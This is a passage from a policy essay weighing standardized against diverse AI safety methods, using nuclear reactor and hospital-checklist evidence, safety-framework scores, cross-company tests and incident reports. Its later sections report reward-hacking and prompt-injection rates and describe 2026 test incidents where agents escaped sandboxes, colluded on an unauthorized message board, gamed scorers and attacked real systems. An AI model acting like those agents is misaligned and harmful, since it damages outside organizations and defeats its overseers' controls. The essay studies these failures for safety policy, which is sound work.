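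The comparison also cannot separate the effects of France's designs from those of its institutions. EDF ordered all the reactors and managed their construction, one company supplied the main nuclear equipment, and the government supported the program for decades. The think tank ITIF (2025) argues that the United States neither can nor should copy this structure. If AI developers agreed on one method but remained rivals with separate suppliers and customers, they would be standardizing without the institutions France had.

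China's experience is another reason not to credit standardization alone for lower costs. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that construction costs there halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly stable. The fall cannot have come from settling on one design, because China was still buying reactors from several countries. Liu and colleagues emphasize domestic suppliers, stable regulation and good management, although they believe coordinated standardization helped later. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power, uses data on almost 60 percent of the plants built worldwide to dispute the view that costs normally rise with experience.

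How well plants run after construction bears more directly on safety. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) found that American plants performed worse than French ones partly because American utilities used several types of reactor technology, and partly because few American sites had more than one reactor. France had more uniform designs and more reactors per site. Operating performance is still an imperfect measure of safety. A plant may run for months without interruption because its staff maintain it well, or because they have put off an inspection.

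### The corrosion shutdowns of 2021 and 2022

French officials knew early on that a problem in one reactor could turn up in every reactor of its series. Such a problem appeared in October 2021, when EDF reported signs of cracking in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux 1, a reactor of the N4 series. According to EDF (2023), inspectors had been looking for damage caused by changes in temperature, and an inspection in 2011 had found nothing. Laboratory tests identified stress corrosion, in which metal under strain cracks in a corrosive environment. All four of the reactor's parallel emergency lines showed signs of damage near the same two welds, so the duplicate lines gave little protection against a fault in their shared design.

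Civaux 2 had the same design and had not yet undergone this inspection. EDF shut it down early and found similar signs, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) by ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority. EDF also stopped the other two N4 reactors, at Chooz, and found corrosion there. A routine inspection then revealed smaller cracks at Penly 1, which belonged to the older P′4 series.

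EDF had twelve reactors out of service for checks or repairs by May 2022. World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue* reports the ASN chairman's count by size.

| Reactor size | In service | Shut for corrosion checks or repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 megawatts (N4) | 4 | 4 |
| 1,300 megawatts (P4 and P′4) | 20 | 5 |
| 900 megawatts | 32 | 3 |

The twelve reactors represented about a quarter of the fleet's capacity. ASN later reported that EDF had shut about fifteen reactors or kept them shut for longer. France lost so much nuclear output in 2022 partly because of corrosion and partly because EDF was overhauling old reactors and catching up on maintenance postponed during the pandemic. Some of the reactors turned out to have no cracks in the parts EDF examined. But EDF could not know this in advance, so a suspected fault in a shared design was enough to stop them.

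Because the reactors were similar, inspectors also knew where to look. After the discovery at Civaux 1, they could check the same welds in its three sister reactors without waiting for each to show a problem. EDF also reexamined old inspection results from all its reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking* reports that EDF was looking for signals that inspectors had once dismissed as spurious. Inspectors had apparently missed some of the damage because they shared a way of reading the results, and once EDF recognized the mistake, it could correct it at every reactor.

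The differences between series also helped. EDF compared reactors representing each of its models and concluded that the layout of the pipes, and the stresses on them, largely determined where cracks formed. ASN credits this work with identifying the reactors most at risk, the four N4s and the twelve P′4s. EDF decided to replace the vulnerable pipes in all sixteen by the end of 2023. If every French reactor had used the N4 layout, EDF could not have made this comparison, and the whole fleet would have been under suspicion. Having several reactors of each design also mattered, because if every reactor had been unique, no sister plants would have shown that the first case was more than an isolated defect.

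The two most vulnerable series were also the ones that had moved furthest from the Westinghouse design. This complicates the usual lesson about shared flaws, though it does not prove that the older design was safer overall. Sixteen reactors shared a weakness that may have arisen because France replaced a well-tested design with its own. A policy of deliberate diversity would have created more new designs, each used in fewer plants.

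The cracks caused no accident, so the main harm to France was lost electricity. That harm depended on how many reactors stopped at once, as in the intermediate case where simultaneous failures do extra harm. ASN concluded that the power system needs spare capacity. Without it, a regulator that finds a fault in most of a country's reactors must choose between a power shortage and letting doubtful plants run. An AI regulator could face a similar choice if hospitals, banks and government offices depended on systems that all used one faulty safety method. Diversity would make it easier to switch off the affected systems because others could take over some of their work.

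### Hospitals with the same checklist and different results

Hospitals have tested the same safety practices at many sites at once. Pronovost and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, followed 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, that were trying to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. The program promoted five steps already supported by evidence: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible, and removing catheters once they were no longer needed. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after about a year and a half.

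The study had no comparison group, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Bion and colleagues reported in *'Matching Michigan'* (2013) that infections also fell sharply in an English program modeled on the study, but that the decline did not speed up after staff received the training. They thought much of the decline was part of a wider improvement in infection control.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The checklist had surgical teams confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients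 with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. This study also had no separate control group.

Ontario then provided a much larger test under ordinary conditions. The province required hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists, and nearly all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with the odds of death falling by up to about 20 percent, but not with anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

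Part of the difference may be due to the patients. Even before using the checklist, Ontario had a lower death rate than the eight hospitals had after introducing it, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. The way hospitals used the checklist probably mattered too. Staff can tick off an item without doing the check, and in an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used the checklist, even though hospitals reported almost complete compliance.

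The Michigan program involved much more than a checklist. Hospitals put the necessary supplies on one cart, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly saw its own infection figures. The units had also volunteered. In the eight-hospital study, the share of patients who received all six safety measures that researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent, so the checklist had changed what staff did. A mandate can make hospitals adopt the same checklist without changing what their staff do.

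An AI safety method could fail in the same way. Suppose a law required every developer to have experts attack its model before release. One company might give skilled attackers several weeks and delay the product if they succeeded, while another hired a small team for two days and filed its report. Officially, both would be using the same method. The second company would add risk even if the method itself were sound, and regulators would overestimate how much experience the industry had with it. They could guard against this by checking what the attackers did and what the company changed afterward.

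### Tested practices and survivable failures

The hospital programs mostly spread practices that doctors already had good reason to trust. This record supports standardizing precautions of known value that AI developers neglect, such as restricting what an AI agent can access during a test. It offers much less guidance on choosing among promising methods when nobody knows which will work on more capable models.

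People also had time to learn from most of the failures in these records. Patients died of infections and surgical complications, but each death was a separate event, and researchers could count thousands of cases to see whether a practice helped. The reactor industry survived Three Mile Island and changed its equipment and training afterward. In France, engineers could cut out a piece of pipe, examine the cracks in a laboratory and replace the same section in other reactors. AI developers can learn this way from ordinary failures, but not from one that nobody survives, and their tools for examining the inside of a model are much less conclusive than a laboratory examination of a pipe.

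Reactor designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one plant remains useful for years at other plants of the same design. Even so, American companies had trouble keeping plants alike. Duke Power, a utility, planned identical reactors at two sites, but new environmental and safety rulings forced changes to the cooling systems at the second. AI developers replace their leading models far more often than utilities replace reactors, so experience with a shared method may go out of date much sooner.

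Neither case is an example of deliberate diversity. American reactors differed because of competition, local conditions and changing rules, and hospitals that lacked a checklist were not using a rival method. We can therefore learn more from this evidence about the costs of unplanned variety than about how much protection well-planned variety might provide. Planning would not remove all of those costs, since regulators would still have to review every design and operators would still need separate training for each.

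## Comparisons of AI developers' current safety practices

AI companies' safety practices differ without anyone having planned it, much as American reactors did. Several organizations have compared the companies' published policies, graded their conduct or run identical tests on their models. These comparisons can show how far the weaker developers lag and which precautions they omit.

### What the companies promise

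Many large developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

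| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

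Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 cover all nine elements. Naver and NVIDIA cover five each, and Cohere covers four. Companies most often leave out the element of testing models with good instructions and enough tools. Without these, a model may fail at a dangerous task that it could otherwise do, and its developer may then release it without the safeguards it needs.

Policies that share an element can still define it differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft's "high" level covers meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one. If one company reports that its model has crossed its threshold and another reports that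 its model has not, those reports don't show which model is more dangerous. These are differences in tests rather than in safety methods, and they slow learning across the industry.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the same twelve policies in much more detail. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored each policy against 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The six companies that cover all nine of METR's elements scored between 18 and 34 percent, so policies that cover the same elements can differ greatly in detail.

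Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
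| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Even Anthropic would gain 20 points by copying whichever company scored highest on each criterion, which would bring it to 54 percent. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores also selects the graders' most generous judgments. But the weaker companies clearly omit many precautions that a competitor has already promised to take. Most of them have no senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve policies don't mention internal audits.

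These scores rate companies' promises without checking what the companies do, which may be more or less than they promised. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The criteria also give a company credit for having a threshold, even one too high to catch anything. SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, which came third. Anthropic replaced its own policy in February 2026, after the scoring had ended.

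AI companies' conduct can fall short of their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of whether companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models from theft. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared also promise to protect models from theft.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses more than written policies in its *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026 edition). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and a survey of the companies. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in the three categories closest to safety methods. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers.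 Current harms includes safety benchmarks, incident handling and military use. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
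| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

On a scale from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, the top three companies average between 1.8 and 2.1 across these three columns. Meta, in fourth place, averages 0.7. The top three, whose systems are the most capable and whose choice of method matters most, therefore have similar grades, well above those of the other companies.

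Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet both did better on current harms than Meta, whose framework contains all nine of METR's elements. A ranking of developers by their documents can therefore differ from a ranking by how their models behave. Even rankings that rely heavily on documents disagree. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on a broader range of evidence, also gave Google DeepMind 20 percent but gave Meta 5 percent.

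The Index has weaknesses that its publisher mostly acknowledges. Companies control what they disclose, so the graders can't always distinguish a company with poor practices from a company that has good practices but discloses little about them. Four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is a political position more than a safety practice. The graders chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the graders disagreed.

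Mistral objected that the framework does not suit developers of open models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair as it applies to methods, because a filter on a developer's own servers doesn't protect a copy of the model on somebody else's computer. An open developer therefore needs other safeguards, but the model is no less dangerous if those safeguards fail.

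### The same tests on different models

Some testers avoid relying on developers' disclosures by testing the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, runs 17 sets of tests on leading models, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results. One set measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

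Another set measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3 percent of cases and against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3 percent. A single grade for each company would hide the fact that Google had the best reported result on prompt injection and one of the worst on the other danger, though with different models.

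With gaps this large, diversity may bring almost no benefit. Suppose two developers face the same attacks and both use copies of Argon. Attackers defeat both in 2.3 percent of cases. If one developer switches to Nemotron and the two models fail independently, attackers still defeat both in 2.2 percent of cases, and the chance that they defeat at least one rises from 2.3 to 94.4 percent. If the developer instead switched to a model stronger than Nemotron, one that failed independently in 20 percent of cases, attackers would defeat both in only 0.5 percent.

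FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", rests on the assumption that a failure in any one model is enough to cause harm. That assumption fits an attacker who is free to choose the model that is cheapest to break.

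A model could do well on tests like these by refusing nearly everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that also checks whether models still answer harmless requests. The company can apply the index to any model without knowing which safety method its developer used.

Although Argon and Nemotron took identical tests, the whole difference in their results can't be attributed to their safety methods, because the models also differ in size, purpose and training. The tests still let outsiders check developers' claims. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what the developers report.

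### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

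On OpenAI's factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time and so made relatively few mistakes. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often but also made far more mistakes. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to break their safeguards. On most of its own tests, Anthropic judged that o3 behaved about as well as the Claude models or better, but it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much more willing to help with harmful requests.

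OpenAI cautioned that these comparisons were not exact. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's and had different access to them. The models could not search the web during the factual questions, although the finished products often could. OpenAI ran the Claude models both with and without extended reasoning, and the setting affected some scores. Automatic graders marked many of the answers, and OpenAI's staff found some wrong marks when they read a sample.

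The factual questions also show that the scoring rule can determine which company appears safer. A rule that counts only wrong answers favors Claude, and one that counts only helpful answers favors o3. A single shared test would have made the results easier to compare, but it would have built one of these preferences into every company's results. Using its own tests let each company look for problems that the other had not thought to measure.

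Government AI institutes have had similar difficulties. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and institutes from more countries later joined exercises on other languages and on AI agents. The institutes wanted, among other things, to learn how to make their tests consistent, and they reported that small differences in procedure could change a model's results. Because the exercises varied the testing and kept the model the same, they are relevant to the cost of using different tests but did not measure the cost of using different safety methods.

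### How much work the companies duplicate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much safety work AI developers duplicate, and comparable figures for safety staff and spending are also lacking. Four of the nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, which includes questions about safety teams, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Even full staff numbers would not measure how much duplicated work is wasted, because a second team that runs the same experiment may catch a mistake the first one made.

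The burden on outside reviewers is easier to measure. Stelling and colleagues made 780 judgments to compare twelve differently organized policies on 65 criteria. They read over 100 pages of policy, wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores and suggest improvements, and rescored policies that changed during the work. If the companies had followed one policy, 65 judgments would have been enough. A common outline with different contents would still have required all 780, but each would have been quicker because the relevant passages would have been easy to find.

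Organizations also save effort by sharing and reusing work. Anthropic used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, when it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it did not have to write all of its own questions. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The Future of Life Institute borrowed indicators and evidence from SaferAI, and Artificial Analysis built its index from four public evaluations and one of its own. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement, and in April it announced a series of technical reports on safety frameworks.

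Deliberate diversity would split less effort than it might seem to, because developers could keep sharing such tests, software and information. It would still split the work of developing and refining each method, and there are no figures for that work.

### Neglect and deliberate diversity

These gaps come mostly from neglect and competition, so supporters of deliberate diversity can rightly object that the gaps do not measure the proposal's costs. A planned arrangement would presumably choose the most promising alternatives, test them and require each developer to apply its method thoroughly. Companies would then differ much less than Anthropic and Mistral do.

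The cost could also be larger than the present gaps. The three leaders have similar grades partly because each can adopt whatever seems to work. If a regulator required two of them to give up a clearly better method, the gap among them could grow. Measuring the cost would require something like a trial in which similar developers applied different methods to similar models with equal care, and none of the comparisons comes close to that.

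These comparisons do help to show where developers have something to lose by trying a different approach. In governance, the best existing commitments would together score 75 percent, so a company that ignores them gives up practices that others have shown to be possible. In risk analysis, the best commitments would together score only 39 percent, and the highest grade for existential safety is a D+. Where even the leading approaches look this weak and nobody has shown which is best, a developer that tries another gives up little proven protection, though the alternative could still be worse.

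The comparisons also weaken the case for relying on the variety that already exists. All twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for commitments to look for kinds of danger they had not already listed, and below 25 percent for defining how much risk they are willing to accept. The companies wrote separate policies and left the same gaps, though no standard imposed them, much as programmers at different universities made the same mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

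### What a common minimum would change

Critics of diversity reply that a common minimum standard would improve safety at the weakest developers, whatever the cause of the gaps. The effect depends on how those developers meet the standard. In the earlier example, three developers' methods had failure chances of 5, 10 and 15 percent. If a rule required the third developer to reduce its chance of failure to 10 percent, it could either improve its own method or adopt the second developer's method, along with any hidden flaw in it.

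| Arrangement | At least one fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 27.3% | 0.075% |
| Third developer improves its own method | 23.1% | 0.05% |
| Third developer copies the second | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Everyone copies the first | 5% | 5% |

A minimum level of safety that each developer meets in its own way reduces both the risk that at least one developer fails and the risk that all three do. It is one of the few measures that both sides of the argument have reason to support. Copying one another's methods further reduces the risk that at least one fails but makes it more likely that all three fail. A regulator can therefore specify a level of safety without specifying a method, provided it can measure whether a developer has reached that level. It can't measure this for rare catastrophic failures, so it may have to require particular precautions instead.

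The history of safety frameworks is a partial test of whether a common minimum works. The idea spread from METR and a first company to twelve companies in little more than two years, and Cohere and Naver now have written policies that they might not otherwise have had. But many of the later frameworks lack much of the substance, since the median score is about half of Anthropic's. Six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul, including Mistral, had still published nothing when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, although the policies still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

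By contrast, the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments have put a lasting one in its place. It fits the earlier observation that standards spread leaders' practices to followers but seldom guide the leaders. Weaker practices can spread too. If several companies define acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors, each can relax a little because the others have, and all can end up less careful than any intended. A legal minimum could stop this decline, even if it didn't specify which new methods the leaders should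 use.

Two existing sets of rules set minimum requirements and leave developers free to decide what they do beyond them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must describe how they set thresholds but can choose the thresholds themselves. This leaves room for diversity but also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its framework. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Its signatories must define measurable levels of risk for each serious danger, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

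Governance is probably the easiest part of safety practice to make uniform. Rules could require every company to name a person with the authority to stop a release, allow an outside audit and report its test results in a common form, however it trains its models. At present, the Future of Life Institute can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives, and it recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to overrule the company's safety advisory group. The main uncertainty is whether such rules would reduce harm. Stelling and colleagues assume that better frameworks mean lower risk but have no data to confirm it, and deaths did not measurably fall after almost all of Ontario's hospitals adopted a surgical checklist.

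Surveys suggest that experts would support a minimum of this kind. In a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, 98 percent of 51 respondents agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a 2024 survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts saw three as especially effective and feasible: risk assessments before release, outside audits before release, and reports of safety incidents combined with the sharing of security information. All three are compatible with any safety method. Neither survey was designed to find out whether developers should rely on the same method, so this agreement can't settle the argument over diversity.

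### Fixing a method too early

A minimum requirement that names a particular method could keep it in use after better ones appear. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute already doubt two popular methods, interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring. Interpretability examines a model's internal activity. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The graders objected that "detection is not prevention". If a law required such monitoring, companies that had invested in it would have reason to resist a change, as the reactor suppliers in China did.

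Numerical thresholds can also go out of date. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores more heavily than most other companies. Such scores are easy to check, but Stanford HAI reports that benchmarks are saturating, meaning that leading models score too near the top for the results to distinguish them. A draft of xAI's policy contained specific thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final policy, published in August, omitted them. xAI may have dropped a sensible limit because its model had crossed it, or it may have learned that the limit was in the wrong place. A binding standard would have required the company to defend the change before making it.

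A regulator that requires a particular safety method now may choose the wrong one, but if it waits for a mature method, the weakest developers would go without well-known precautions in the meantime. It can avoid much of this conflict by deciding on each precaution separately. Security against theft, outside audits and serious efforts to bring out a model's abilities are useful with almost any method, so requiring them now carries little risk of choosing the wrong one. The methods used to train and control a model are much less settled, so a rule could let developers choose their own while requiring them to submit to common tests and publish the results.

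Even a carefully limited minimum standard would omit what the industry neglects if it were compiled only from the best existing commitments. The best score among the twelve companies on the search for unknown dangers was 10 percent, so a standard based on their policies would contain almost nothing on the subject. A developer that fully met that standard might conclude that it had done enough.

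## Incident reports and what developers can learn from one another's failures

An incident is often the first sign of a danger that developers had not thought to test for. If they tell one another what happened, others can look for the same problem before it does more harm. This may be harder when developers use different safety methods, because a method's failure is weaker evidence about a different method than about the same method used elsewhere. How much harder depends partly on what developers include in their reports.

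### What another developer needs to know

Suppose one company's AI agent deletes a customer's files, and a competitor wants to know whether its own agent might do the same. The competitor needs to know what kind of system the agent was, how the company had trained it, and the conditions it was working under, such as its task, instructions and available tools. It also needs to know which safeguards were running, because an agent that defeated a monitor is a more serious warning than one that nobody was monitoring.

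The cause of an incident is harder to establish, and the right fix depends on it. If the agent misread an instruction, clearer wording may be enough. But the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a model that deliberately subverts its developer's intentions will also get around a simple filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

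The competitor also needs to know how often agents worked under the same conditions without deleting anything. Suppose company A reports 12 incidents in a year and company B reports 3. A counts every attempt by a model to reach a system outside its test environment, including 10 that its safeguards blocked. B counts only successful attempts, and by that definition A had 2 incidents. A also ran 100,000 tests, while B ran 5,000. Models therefore reached outside systems in 2 of every 100,000 tests at A and 60 of every 100,000 at B, so B's rate was thirty times higher even though A reported four times as many incidents. The comparison would still be unfair if B had given its models much harder tasks.

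### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain this information. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two that accept reports from anyone. On May 5, 2024, the AI Incident Database, which covers real harm and near harm, held 657 incidents. The AIAAIC Repository held 905 and also covers controversies, such as a report that Adobe had trained an image generator on competitors' images.

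The two databases shared only six data fields: an identification number, a title, a description, a date, the system's developer and the company that deployed it. Someone who combined them could count incidents by company but not sort them by cause or by the safeguard that failed. Agarwal and Nene also found too little information to judge how severe the incidents were. Reporting was voluntary, and four people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Tesla deployed the systems involved in 39 of the database's incidents, more than any other company, but that may reflect how many Teslas are on the road and how closely newspapers follow them.

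Definitions of an AI incident still conflict. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database includes near misses. Experts also disagree about whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Mature industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely used system does this for AI.

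Researchers classify incidents in several competing ways, some by cause and others by the harm done. The AI Incident Database offers several of these classifications, though nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. Sidhu and colleagues consider competing classifications less of a problem than conflicting definitions, because one database can use several classifications for different purposes. But a classification based on technology goes out of date, and most incidents would now fall under "other" in one designed before the transformer. A list of safety methods would go out of date in the same way, and faster if developers deliberately kept their methods different.

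The largest gap in incident reports is information about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. They sort causes into features of the system (such as its training), features of the situation (such as the tools available), and errors in the agent's thinking (such as misinterpreting a request). The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, but according to AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, it does not explain how to establish the facts that go into a report.

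### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several developers published much fuller accounts of failures during testing. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day.

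Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incident was in April. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

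Unlike most database entries, these accounts cover nearly everything that another developer would need to know.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System | Mainly an unreleased research model | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model |
| Missing safeguards | Protections used in released products; monitoring of written reasoning | Classifiers and monitoring used on released models |
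| Conditions | Very hard tasks, some impossible, in an environment that OpenAI believed was sealed | Hacking exercises with open internet access, though the instructions said there was none |
| First stated cause | Cheating, persistence, unauthorized communication and goals picked up from other agents | A misconfigured test environment |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the attack, out of tens of thousands launched | 6 test runs out of 141,006 reviewed |

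The last row shows why failures are hard to count. OpenAI had one incident and Anthropic three, but 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, compared with six of Anthropic's test runs. OpenAI's agents drew one another into the attack, so the 700 were not separate failures. Anthropic's first review covered runs where it believed a model could have obtained internet access, and the six were about 4 in every 100,000 of those. The rate among runs that really had access may have been much higher.

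OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It also requires monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

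### How the stated causes changed

On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developer intends). By August 31, it was also blaming the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic added that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

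The OECD incident monitor's automatically generated entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), gives the earlier explanation, attributing the access to misconfigured test environments. A developer who relied on this entry would check network settings but might never test whether its own models stop when they discover that a target is real.

Accounts of OpenAI's case also differ. OpenAI says that a primary driver of the attack was attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, because they already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scorer would reject them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive METR describes.

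METR had unusual access to the evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, though it says they are often unreliable. If investigators with this much evidence can disagree with the company about motives, a brief answer about causes on a standard form deserves little trust.

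### Whether one disclosure led to others

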